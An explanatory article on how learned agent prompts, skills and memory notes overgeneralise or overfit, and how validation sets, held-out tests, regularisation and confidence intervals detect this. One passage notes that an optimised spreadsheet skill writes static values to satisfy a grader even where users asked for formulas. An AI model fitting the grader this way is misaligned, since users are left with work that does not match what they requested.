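# Overgeneralisation of learned procedures: how to measure it and when a validation set reveals it

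## Learned procedures and the ways they fail on new cases

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a company's order database. Developers often let these agents learn from example cases. The agent attempts the cases, a person or a second model studies the attempts, and the lessons guide the agent on later cases. A *learned procedure* is a set of instructions, or a way of behaving, that the agent gained this way and reuses on other cases. Developers usually check a new procedure on a further set of cases, the validation set, before they rely on it. A procedure can pass that check and still fail afterwards, for reasons that need quite different remedies.

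Learned procedures come in four kinds. A *prompt* is the standing instruction that a model reads before each task. A *skill* is a longer written procedure, with steps, advice on tools and known pitfalls. It is added to the model's context (the text the model reads while it works) and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Memory notes* are shorter than skills, and an agent typically writes them in one session and reads them in another. A *policy* is a way of acting that training has put into the model's weights, so there is no text to inspect.

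*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature on skills, describes a skill as having four parts: an applicability condition C, which returns yes or no for a given situation and goal; the instructions or code π that pick the actions; a termination condition T; and an interface R through which other programs can call the skill. Many failures of learned procedures involve C. A plain prompt template has no such condition, and an automatically written skill may state it badly or leave it out. The survey also cites the SkillsBench benchmark, on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

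### The loop that produces them

An *optimiser* is a program that improves a procedure automatically. It starts from an initial version, the *seed*, and most optimisers then repeat the same steps. The optimiser runs the agent with the current procedure on some training cases and records each attempt. A language model reads the records and scores and proposes an edit. The optimiser then scores the edited version, the *candidate*, on validation cases, and a rule called the *gate* determines whether the candidate replaces the current procedure.

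*TeleTune* (2026) applies this loop to recordings of users at work. Under one skill that passed its gate, if a list filter does not offer the value the agent needs, the agent should run the filter as it stands instead of guessing a value. The optimiser wrote that rule from a single recording, in which the user had left the "assigned to" condition empty and clicked Run, while the model had filled in a user name. One recording cannot establish how widely the rule applies, even though it sounds sensible.

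GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) is an optimiser that keeps a pool of prompts. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) started it from very simple seed prompts. For a system that answers questions by searching twice, the seed was one line telling the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search. The evolved prompt is a page of advice that includes a hint to look up the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish.

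Each round of GEPA goes like this:

1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool and runs it on a handful of training cases, three in the published experiments.
2. A reflection model reads the records, together with written feedback such as error messages or a list of documents that the search missed, and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same handful of cases. If the average score does not improve, GEPA drops it.
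4. If the average improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation case.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, but it chooses parents for new prompts differently. For each validation case, it records the best score so far and which prompts reached it. It excludes a prompt as a parent if the prompt has the best score on no case, or if another prompt scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It then picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that have the best score on more cases. A prompt that handles a few awkward cases well can therefore become a parent even if its average is mediocre. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained an average of 12.4 points over the seed prompt, compared with 6.1 points for a version that always chose the top-scoring prompt as the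 parent.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) traces one complete GEPA run on competition mathematics with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The seed prompt scored 0.859 on 100 validation problems, on a scale that combines correctness, format and completed calls. The first rewrite, with instructions to output only the boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals, scored 0.8675. A rewrite of that version added a convention for multiple-choice answers and scored 0.9185. Two further proposals failed on their small sets of training problems and were not run on the validation set. The last proposal scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it led on some problems, but the 0.9185 prompt was selected. On 250 problems not used in the optimisation, the selected prompt raised the share of correct answers from 85.2% to 90.8%.

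*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillOpt, a method for revising a single skill document. By default, it runs the agent on 40 training cases per step. A separate editing model reads the failures and successes in groups of eight and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. SkillOpt merges and ranks the proposals and applies at most four, a limit that falls to two during the run, so that no single step can rewrite the whole document. It accepts the revised document only if it scores strictly higher than the current one on the validation cases. Rejected edits are stored in a buffer that the editing model reads in later steps to avoid proposing them again. After each full pass through the training data from the second onwards, SkillOpt also compares the old and new skills on the same 20 training cases and writes longer-term guidance, which must pass the same validation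 check.

In six runs that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the finished skills contain only one to four accepted edits, though the paper reports the best or equal-best result in all 52 of its comparisons.

The distinction between prompts and skills is blurry. GEPA's *automatically learning skills for coding agents* (2026) describes using the GEPA loop to write skills for a software repository, with tasks that another program generates from the code. A more important difference between SkillOpt and GEPA is when they use validation scores. SkillOpt keeps an edit only if the edited document scores higher than the previous version on the validation set. GEPA adds a candidate to its pool based on a few training cases, then uses validation scores to help choose parents and to pick the final winner. Both programs use the same validation cases repeatedly.

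### Three data sets and the generalisation gap

Developers need a third set of cases because of that repeated use. The optimiser writes the procedure from the *training set* and uses the *validation set* to choose among versions. Developers keep the *test set* out of the process until the choice is final, then use it to get the score they report. The sizes of these sets vary a good deal. Agrawal and colleagues used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test questions for HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents. SkillOpt's default split is 2:1:7, so its validation set is the smallest of the three.

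Write V(s) for the average score of a procedure s on the validation set and T(s) for its average on the test set. The *generalisation gap* is

gap(s) = V(s) − T(s)

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024) defines the gap this way for prompts. Agrawal and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so their gap has the opposite sign. Under the first definition, a positive gap is the usual indicator of *overfitting*, or scoring better on the cases used to build or choose a procedure than on new ones.

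The plain gap has a weakness. One set may simply be harder than the other. Giummarra and colleagues ran SkillOpt on HotpotQA with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the final skill scored 0.776 on 100 validation questions and 0.789 on 500 test questions. By the formula there is no overfitting at all. But the starting skill had scored only 0.620 on the validation questions, while the plain one-line prompt scored 0.822 on the test questions. The skill had gained 15.6 points on one set and lost 3.2 on the other. It is safer, then, to compare gains over the seed s₀:

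gap in gain = [V(s) − V(s₀)] − [T(s) − T(s₀)]

which comes to 18.8 points here. (Part of the test loss may be due to the text wrapped around the skill, which the one-line prompt lacked.)

### A refund skill

In a hypothetical example, an online shop's support agent handles refund requests. Its seed prompt is a single line telling it to resolve each request according to the shop's policy. A case counts as solved if the agent does what the policy prescribes. With the seed prompt, the agent solves 26 of 40 validation cases, or 65%. In many of its failures on the training cases, the agent asks for photographs or hands the customer over to a human colleague, even though the order is only $15.

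An optimiser works on this and tries ten candidates. The best of them is a skill whose central rule reads "refund any order under $50 at once". It solves 31 of the 40 cases, or 77.5%. A case that the candidate solves and the current procedure does not is a *win*, and the reverse is a *regression*. The skill has seven wins and two regressions:

| | Skill solves the case | Skill fails the case |
|---|---|---|
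| Seed solves the case | 24 | 2 |
| Seed fails the case | 7 | 7 |

The shop also sells gift cards. A customer may have spent a card before asking for a refund, so the policy requires the agent to check the balance first. The skill skips this check, so it is wrong for every gift-card order. These orders are all under $50 and make up 5% of live traffic, but none are among the 40 validation cases.

### Where the rule holds and where the agent applies it

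Let W be the situations in which the rule is warranted, also called its *scope*, and let A be the situations in which the agent applies it. *Overgeneralisation* is the part of A outside W, written A ∖ W. For the refund skill, A is all orders under $50, W is those orders except gift cards, and A ∖ W is the gift-card orders.

The definition follows *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that carry notes from one session to the next. W is the set of situations in which the lesson from the original interaction is warranted, and A is the set in which the agent acts on its memory. In the paper's minimal example, acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. A note can read "act, in context c₀", or it can drop the condition and read "act". An agent that follows its notes to the letter does no harm with the first note.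 With the second, its rate of harmful actions is the probability that a new situation is not c₀. Testing the agent only in c₀ will never reveal this fault, because the remembered action is still correct there.

A describes behaviour, which may extend to cases that the wording of the rule doesn't cover. Liang and colleagues found that agents overgeneralise both when they write a note and when they later act on one.

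W is often harder to determine than A. One rule in SkillOpt's finished spreadsheet skill is to write calculated values into the cells rather than rely on Excel to recalculate them. Yang and colleagues explain that this suits a grader that reads cell values, even where the request mentions formulas. An office worker who asks for a formula probably wants one that updates when the numbers change. For that person the rule falls outside W, but no case in the benchmark would reveal this.

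This is also why overgeneralisation and overfitting are separate problems. The generalisation gap compares two samples of cases. If the shop draws its test set from the same records as its validation set, and those records contain no gift cards, the refund skill may score 77.5% on both. Its gap is then zero, but A ∖ W is as large as before. The fault affects none of the 40 validation cases, 5% of requests in an ordinary week, and presumably more just after Christmas, so the damage it does depends on the traffic.

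### Rules that are too narrow and scores that are lucky

A rule can also be too narrow. The set W ∖ A contains the situations in which the rule would have helped but the agent did not apply it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) sorts bad memory notes into over-general, over-specialised and worthless ones. An over-general note from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, recommends a lighter, a fire source or an oven for tasks that change the state of a substance, though some of those tasks call for freezing. An over-specialised note is tied to particular objects or steps and is of little use elsewhere. The refund skill would be too narrow if it read "refund any phone case under $50 at once". This error usually does less harm than over-generalising, because outside A the agent falls back on what it did before, so the shop misses some of the improvement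 but does not lose money in any new way. The same rule can also be too broad, for example if it applies to phone-case gift sets that need a check.

The remaining possibility is that the rule has no effect and the score rose by chance. Language models vary from run to run, so the same skill can solve 26 cases today and 29 tomorrow. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) simulated candidates that were no different from the version they were meant to replace, and a gate that required only a higher score accepted 24 to 41% of them. This happens because a second run of the same skill is equally likely to score higher or lower than the first, apart from ties. The risk of a chance gain grows when the optimiser tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The part of a validation gain that comes from this picking is called *selection inflation*.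 The refund skill was the best of ten, so we must assume that some of its gain is selection inflation.

### Why one average cannot separate them

Suppose that the refund rule changes nothing where the agent does not apply it. The gain that the optimiser observes on the validation set is then

observed gain = a·g − b·h + noise

Here a is the share of validation cases in which the agent applies the rule rightly, and g is the average improvement on those cases; b is the share in which the agent applies it wrongly, and h is the average harm on those cases. The optimiser receives only the value of the left-hand side, which is 12.5 points for the refund skill.

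Three very different candidates could produce that number. The actual skill has b = 0 on the 40 cases because they include no gift cards, so h could take any value without affecting the score. The phone-case rule would score equally well if phone cases were common among the 40, since a would then be much higher in validation than in live traffic. A harmless rewording of the seed has g = 0, so its 12.5 points would be entirely noise. On live traffic, the rewording would stay at 65%, and the phone-case rule would score higher by an amount that depends on how many phone cases the shop sells.

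If the refund skill really solves 77.5% of ordinary requests and no gift-card orders, it would solve 0.95 × 77.5%, or about 73.6%, of all requests. That still beats the seed by more than eight points, so even an average over live traffic would not reveal that every gift-card refund went out unchecked.

The case-by-case record contains more information than the average, which *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls a "lossy projection" of that record. With w wins and ℓ regressions among n cases, the average changes by (w − ℓ)/n. The refund skill reaches its 31 solved cases with seven wins and two regressions. It would reach the same total with five wins and no regressions, or with 14 wins and nine regressions, though nine regressions would be about a third of the cases the seed solved. Counting wins and regressions separately distinguishes these outcomes. It does not show whether the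 two regressions are noise or real harm, and it provides no information about gift cards, because the record contains no gift-card cases.

Averaging results separately for each kind of case reveals more. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) took lessons that an agent had written after single episodes and measured each lesson's effect on four groups of cases: the original episode and its close neighbours, new cases of the intended kind, *boundary cases* (similar cases where the rule should not apply), and tasks the agent could already do. Many lessons helped on new cases of the intended kind but did harm on boundary cases, and broad lessons with vague conditions did the most harm. The study was exploratory and rated the specificity of each lesson only coarsely. Some of the harmful lessons contained a sound rule with too wide a scope, and narrowing the scope kept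 much of the benefit. The refund skill looks like one of these. An exception for gift cards would fix it, but someone has to think of gift cards before they can be put in a group and scored.

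## How prompts and skills come to fit the examples they were built from

The rule in the refund skill is too broad. Optimisers often make the opposite mistake and write a rule tailored to the few cases they were given. A text can overfit in this way even though no weights change, because the optimiser edits it to raise a score and can change it in many ways. In the extreme, a prompt of a few hundred words could list the answers to every training case.

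The process is usually more gradual. The editing model reads a handful of failures and writes a rule that would have prevented them. So few cases don't show which of their features matter and which are accidental, so some accidental features end up in the rule. The next round brings new failures and another rule. Deleting an old rule could bring back the failures it was written to prevent, so the text mostly grows. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth in TextGrad, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt in response to written criticism. The prompt grew on average from 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 351 over 12 steps, which used 36 training examples in all.

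Suppose that one of the refund agent's training failures is a request about a cracked $15 phone case, where the agent asked for a photograph. An optimiser could draw either of these rules from it:

- Overfitted: "If a phone case arrives cracked, refund the $15 and do not ask for a photograph."
- General: "Refund any order under $50 at once."

Both rules fix the training case, but only the second helps with a faulty $15 charger. The first rule mentions "phone case" and "cracked" only because the sample happened to contain those words. A rule can apply to a single product without being overfitted, as with an exception for gift cards that the shop's policy requires.

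### Answers that leak into the text

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran a small experiment that shows how closely a prompt can fit the examples it was built from. The task was to decide whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. With 30 training items, their optimiser raised accuracy on 64 test items from 68.8% to 73.4%. They then gave the optimiser those same test items as feedback, and accuracy on them reached 95.3%. The extra 22 points came from the optimiser having seen those particular items.

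In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser not to reuse any scenario from the cases, even with the names changed. They also searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the data sets. Of the 19 prompts, 16 contained none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a True/False answer pattern. This search would miss paraphrased text.

*FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) checks skills for leaks of meaning. Its agent writes a skill for each programming task that it has repeatedly failed, and it can consult the correct code change (the patch) as it writes. A second model judges whether a reader could reconstruct the patch from the skill. If so, the agent has to rewrite the skill. In a sample labelled by two people, the judge caught 78% of the leaks they agreed on, so some solutions probably still get through. A small model trained on the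 attempts that the skills had made successful solved 66.2% of a separate set of programming tasks when the skills were filtered and 63.6% when they were not.

### What held-out tests found

A *harness* is the software around an agent's model: its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Some optimisers rewrite all of it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies reported final scores on the same benchmark tasks they had used to improve the harness. They therefore split the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. On the test tasks, the average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the optimiser revised the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

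The results support a weaker conclusion than the strong tendency to overfit that Wang and colleagues see in them. Even when they evolved and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks, the share solved at the first attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to new tasks. The test set has 34 tasks, each run twice, and each model's score on it changed by about one attempt in 68. A modest real improvement could go undetected in a test set that small. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench is insensitive to the harness, since a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that a model can solve at all. If so, the optimiser may have found no general improvements because few were available.

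Wang and colleagues got quite different results on long games, where they let the agent rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while it played. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player must discover the rules and is scored on how efficiently it acts compared with a person. On the 25 public games, rewriting the harness raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, compared with repeated attempts under a fixed harness. The gains were smaller on five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. In all of these games the agent adapted its harness to the game on which it was scored, so the results don't measure transfer. They do show that a close fit can be useful, and it becomes a problem only when someone reuses the harness elsewhere.

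*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger failure. Singh reimplemented GEPA and ran it with GPT-4o-mini on 30 multi-step arithmetic training problems. On 50 test problems, the optimised prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs, while the seed prompt scored 62.4%. A fixed prompt written for such problems scored 70.0% without any training examples. Singh attributes the failure to overfitting, because with 30 examples a cluster of similar failures can push the prompt towards a strategy that suits only those problems.

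An overfitted prompt should at least do well on its training problems, though. In the one run for which Singh gives the figure, the prompt solved 36.7% of them after the first round, hardly more than the seed's roughly 33%. The optimiser may instead have damaged the prompt, for example by adding an instruction that disrupted the model's reasoning or its answer format. The seed also did much better on the test problems than on the training problems, which suggests that the two sets were not comparable. On logic puzzles, with equally little data, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the seed. Singh's experiment shows that optimising on 30 examples can do serious harm, but it does not establish the cause.

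Mitra and Mahmud's main study gives a better idea of what usually happens. They optimised prompts for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, for up to three rounds, mostly with about 25 to 30 cases each for training and validation. In the seventeen runs that ended with an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Selection inflation probably explains part of the shortfall, because most runs returned the version with the best validation score. From the second round on, the optimiser also read the validation cases.

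The averages hide large differences between tasks. Ten of the 17 runs were on multiple-choice exam questions, where both gains were under three points. These are the other seven, in percentage points:

| Task | Model | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing private details from a request | GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Removing private details from a request | GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 | 10.5 |
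| Following exact formatting constraints | GPT-4.1 Mini | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| Following exact formatting constraints | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 4.8 |
| Classifying hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Classifying hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.2 | −3.3 |

Reading a prompt is not a reliable way to find out whether it will transfer. The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, doesn't look overfitted. It is a six-step procedure for checking whether there is a statement, whether someone made it out of court and what it is meant to prove. A lawyer might take it for a sensible checklist, and it retells none of the cases. It raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test cases it solved only one more than the seed prompt, gaining seven and losing six. The overfitting presumably comes from which exceptions the procedure mentions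 and how strongly they are worded.

Prompts can also be optimised with little overfitting. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) optimised the short descriptions an agent uses to decide which tool to call. They worked on 48 tools from the ToolBench benchmark, using 20 requests that should trigger each tool and 20 that should not. On up to 100 held-out requests per tool, average F1, which falls when the agent misses a call or makes a wrong one, rose from 70.6 to 75.1. Tools that gained more in training also tended to gain more on held-out requests (a rank correlation of 0.66), and only two of the 48 showed overfitting.

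That count depends on the thresholds. Zhou and colleagues counted a tool as overfitted if its description gained more than 20 points in training and fewer than five on held-out requests. A tool whose description gained 15 points in training and none on held-out requests would not be counted. Still, the correlation and the average gain are consistent with the count.

The same paper describes two of nine skills in a Microsoft chat agent as overfitted. The descriptions of these two skills gained 31 and 28 points in training, but Zhou and colleagues write that neither beat the manually tuned description on held-out cases. The paper's results table, however, lists both as higher, at 81.0 and 79.7, compared with 79.4 for the manual versions. These scores are for the whole agent with one description replaced, so they are not a sensitive test of whether a single skill got better or worse.

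The tool descriptions transferred so well because they had lacked general information, and a few failures were enough to show what was missing. Most started as uninformative stubs, and a single rewrite gained 4.45 points, nearly as much as the 5.07 gained from up to 30 rounds. Prompts for removing private details may be similar, since one instruction to replace every name, employer and place covers most failures. Errors on hearsay cases and competition problems, by contrast, have many different causes. This pattern is an interpretation of small studies on different tasks, none of which was designed to test it.

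### Two ways to measure the case-specific part

The gap in gain, defined earlier as the gain on one set minus the gain on another, is a single total for a finished procedure. A developer may also want to know how much of a particular text is tied to its source case and which edit made the text worse.

Lv and colleagues answered the first question with a swap test. They took programming tasks that an agent had failed five times and that shared a code repository with at least one other such task. Each task had a short hint specific to it and a skill that set out when it applied, the principles a fix must respect, common pitfalls and an order of investigation. The agent then attempted each task four times, once each with the task's own hint, its own skill, the hint of a sibling task from the same repository, and the sibling's skill.

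retention = tasks solved with a sibling's guidance / tasks solved with their own guidance

The agent solved more tasks with hints than with skills when each came from the task being solved. When the hints and skills were swapped between tasks, it solved more with skills. It kept 59.3% of its successes with skills and 20.8% with hints, so most of a hint's value depended on using it for the task it came from.

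The 59.3% figure is best treated as an upper estimate of how general the skills are, because sibling tasks share a repository and advice about that repository's conventions still helps after the swap. Some of the successes would also have happened without guidance. When Lv and colleagues gave the agent five more unguided attempts at each of the 832 tasks it had failed, it solved 14.3% of them. A developer can correct for this by running the failed cases once more without guidance and subtracting those successes from both numbers.

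Suppose the refund agent writes a note after each of 20 failed requests and then retries them all. It solves 15 when given each request's own note, six when given a note from another request, and three with no note. The raw retention is 6/15, or 40%. Correcting for the three it solves without a note gives (6 − 3)/(15 − 3), or 25%, so three quarters of the gain from the notes was specific to the requests they were written for. High retention would not prove that the notes were right, because a note that is too broad also carries over well to other requests.

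A developer can find the edit that caused the overfitting by scoring each accepted version on the training cases and on an extra set of cases, then tracking the gap between the two gains. The extra set must be hidden from the optimiser and play no part in choosing a version. If both scores rise, the edit probably contained something general. Suppose the refund optimiser adds three sentences, each written for one remaining failure among 40 training cases. The training score rises by 7.5 points and the score on the extra set doesn't change. The gap has widened by 7.5 points, so the developer would examine those three sentences.

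A validation set cannot serve as the extra set if the optimiser can read its cases. In Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay run with GPT-4o-mini, the first edit broke seven of the 25 validation cases and fixed one. The optimiser could read those cases from then on, and its next edit restored seven. After the third edit, validation accuracy had risen from 68% for the seed to 80%, and training accuracy from 72% to 76%. Comparing the two would not have revealed that test accuracy had fallen by two points. Mitra and Mahmud measured test accuracy only for the seed and the returned prompt.

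### Penalising long and narrow text

In statistics, the standard remedy for overfitting is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for complexity to the quantity that the program minimises. Fu and colleagues built TextReg to do this for prompts. They treat a prompt p as a set of rules and give each rule a number between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is, on average, to the inputs the prompt should handle. They call this number scope, but it measures breadth and not correctness. The penalty is

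I(p) = length of p in tokens × (1 − average breadth of its rules)

A refund skill of 100 tokens with an average breadth of 0.9 has a penalty of 10. If an optimiser adds rules for single products until the skill has 500 tokens and an average breadth of 0.3, the penalty rises to 350. The ideal prompt would minimise training error plus λ·I(p), where I(p) is the penalty for prompt p and λ sets its weight.

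Nobody can compute the breadth of a rule directly, so TextReg approximates the penalty with instructions to language models. Each step works like this:

1. A model reads the proposed feedback and classifies it as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style. TextReg keeps only general rules. It also counts how often similar rules have come up before, and a rule that keeps recurring has a better chance of acceptance.
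2. TextReg compares the last two versions of the prompt. If the text has grown by more than 20%, or if a model judges that its rules have become narrower, TextReg writes guidance to shorten or generalise it.
3. The editing model rewrites the prompt using both kinds of feedback. If they conflict and no single edit can satisfy both, the correction to the task takes priority.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder versions with five and seven. The table shows how the prompts performed on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two kinds of puzzle and two small models.

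| Step | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad, tokens | 41 | 246 | 264 | 289 | 351 |
| TextGrad, accuracy (%) | 42.0 | 43.0 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| TextReg, tokens | 41 | 135 | 139 | 152 | 160 |
| TextReg, accuracy (%) | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.0 |

TextGrad's final prompt was more than eight times as long as the seed and did worse on these puzzles. Length explains only part of the difference, because a third optimiser, REVOLVE, produced prompts even shorter than TextReg's but reached only 43.9%.

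Across four small test models and four harder puzzle sets, TextReg beat TextGrad by an average of seven points. But TextReg makes about twice as many calls to the model that writes feedback and edits. When Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number of calls, by keeping the best of eight rewrites at each step, TextReg's average lead shrank to 2.3 points. On the seven-object version of one puzzle, the lead was half a point. With a larger test model, TextReg led ordinary TextGrad by between 1.0 and 2.2 points. The penalty seems to help, but most of the seven-point gain came from extra computation.

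TextGrad scored higher than TextReg on both kinds of new three-object puzzle (92.2% against 91.5%, and 89.8% against 86.0%). TextGrad's prompt would therefore have looked better on an ordinary test set drawn from the training task, even though it did worse on harder puzzles.

A preference for broad rules can also keep a needed exception out of a skill. Suppose one gift-card request finally appears among the refund agent's training cases, and an exception is proposed in the feedback. Because the exception is rare, concerns one product and has never come up before, it looks like a patch for one case by TextReg's criteria, and the filter would probably discard it. The refund skill would then stay short and broad, and the agent would still pay out on spent gift cards.

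*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has a standard that fits this case better. Its method checks every edit to an agent's harness before accepting it. It rejects edits that name a particular task or test, or that respond to words found only in particular tasks. It accepts a reusable criterion if the edit also states when the criterion applies, in terms the agent can check on a task it has never seen. "If the customer may already have used part of the product's value, check what is left before refunding" would meet that standard. It covers gift cards as well as prepaid phone credit, and it doesn't depend on the request that prompted it. Zhang and colleagues report that the harness they evolved this way also worked on held-out tasks and with other models.

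### A guarantee for probable text

A different approach is to prove a limit on how badly a prompt can do on new cases, using PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The theory's simplest form for prompts takes only a few steps.

Let R(p) be the error rate of prompt p on all cases from some source, and R̂(p) its error rate on m cases drawn independently from that source. If p is fixed before the cases are drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that R(p) exceeds R̂(p) by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). An optimiser chooses its prompt after seeing the cases, so the bound has to hold for every prompt it might have chosen.

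To arrange this, choose a small total probability of failure, δ, and divide it among all possible prompts before looking at the cases. Prompt p receives the share P(p), and the shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ·P(p) and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(p) ≤ R̂(p) + √( [ln(1/P(p)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m )

The distribution P is the *prior*. It can be the probability that a language model assigns to the text of the prompt. The term ln(1/P(p)) is then the sum of the negative log probabilities of the tokens, so it grows as the text gets longer or less probable. A short, natural instruction therefore has a tighter guarantee than a long list of peculiar conditions. Full PAC-Bayes bounds also allow a random choice among several prompts, in which case a measure of distance between two distributions replaces ln(1/P(p)).

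Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, calculated such bounds for a classifier of hate speech. They improved the prior by first telling the language model that the text to come was a prompt for this task. Two of their prompts show the effect:

| | "Is this hate speech?" | A 30-word definition of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser minimised | the bound | training error |
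| Cost, ln(1/P(p)) | 17.4 | 83.3 |
| Training error | 0.131 | 0.087 |
| Bound with 160 examples | 0.468 | 0.953 |
| Test error | 0.112 | 0.141 |

The longer prompt fitted the training cases better and did slightly worse on new ones, as expected from the theory, although the difference in test error is within the margin of error. The bounds are very loose. The best one guarantees, with 90% confidence, an error rate below 47% for a prompt whose test error was 11%. That figure counts the last term of the formula once, but the published formula doubles it, which would put the bound at about 61%.

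Madras and colleagues obtained their results with 150 to 300 examples. They note that earlier bounds, which used a prior with no information about the task, gave no useful limit below about 1,000 examples, and that the tight ones used around 10,000. The refund skill had an observed error of 22.5% on its 40 validation cases. If the seven words "refund any order under $50 at once" carry a complexity penalty of about 20, the simple formula guarantees only that the true error is below 75%. A skill of 300 words, with the same penalty per word as the longer hate-speech prompt, would need more than 40,000 cases to reduce the margin added to the observed error to ten points. A fresh test set can be much smaller, because the prompt is fixed before anyone draws the cases and the penalty for its text drops out. With 40 fresh cases, the margin is 17 points.

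The experiments cover one yes-or-no classification task, one model and prompts of about a sentence, which is very different from an agent following a skill through many steps. The theory also has limits that more data would not remove. It assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it offers no guarantee for harder or different tasks. It also bounds only the average error, which hides the gift-card fault. Adding the missing exception to the refund skill would lengthen the text and so loosen the guarantee, unless the training error fell enough to compensate.

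## What a validation set of a given size can show

A developer who fixes a procedure before drawing the validation cases can use methods that give tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality. The shop chose its refund skill as the best of ten candidates, so the skill's 31 solved cases out of 40 are weaker evidence than they look. But even if it had been the only candidate, and the 40 cases were independent random draws from the shop's requests, they would leave considerable uncertainty about its success rate.

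### The range around one score

If a procedure solves a share p of all cases, its score on n random cases typically differs from p by about one *standard error*, √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, using the observed score in place of the unknown p. For the refund skill, the standard error is √(0.775 × 0.225 / 40), or 6.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 65% to 90%.

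That shortcut suits sets of a hundred cases or more. For smaller sets, the *Wilson interval* is more accurate. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that p. For a score of 31 out of 40, it runs from 62% to 88%. If the shop drew many fresh sets of 40 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

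The interval narrows only with the square root of the number of cases. With 310 solved out of 400, it would still run from 73% to 81%.

### Comparing two procedures on the same cases

The seed prompt solved 26 of the 40 cases, and its interval runs from 50% to 78%. The two intervals overlap a lot, but comparing them ignores that both versions handled the same requests, so it can understate how much the shop has learned about which version is better.

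If the shop had scored the seed on one set of 40 requests and the skill on a different 40, one set might have contained harder requests. The standard error of the difference would be √(6.6² + 7.5²), or 10 points, so the gain would be 12.5 points, plus or minus 20 (two standard errors).

When both versions run on the same cases, the shop can subtract case by case. Each win counts as +1, each regression as −1 and every other case as 0. With w wins and ℓ regressions, the standard error of the average difference is

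√( [ (w + ℓ)/n − ((w − ℓ)/n)² ] / n )

With seven wins and two regressions, the standard error is 7.2 points, so the gain is 12.5 points, plus or minus 14 (about two standard errors). The shop would need nearly twice as many cases per version to be this precise if it tested each version on a separate set. Pairing helps when the two versions fail on the same cases. By Miller's formula, it halves the variance of the difference when two models' scores on the same questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. A seed and its edited version run on the same model, so their scores should usually be at least that strongly correlated.

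With only nine changed cases, an exact test is better than a standard error. It takes three steps:

1. Set aside the 31 cases on which both versions got the same result.
2. Assume that the skill is no better than the seed. Each of the other nine cases is then equally likely to be a win or a regression, like the toss of a coin.
3. Calculate the chance of seven or more wins in nine tosses, which is (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or about 0.09.

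This is the p-value of a one-sided test, which means that a skill with no advantage would do at least this well about one time in eleven. It is not the probability that the refund skill has no advantage, which also depends on how often such edits work. The p-value is above the usual limit of 0.05. With two regressions, the skill would have needed nine wins to get below that limit.

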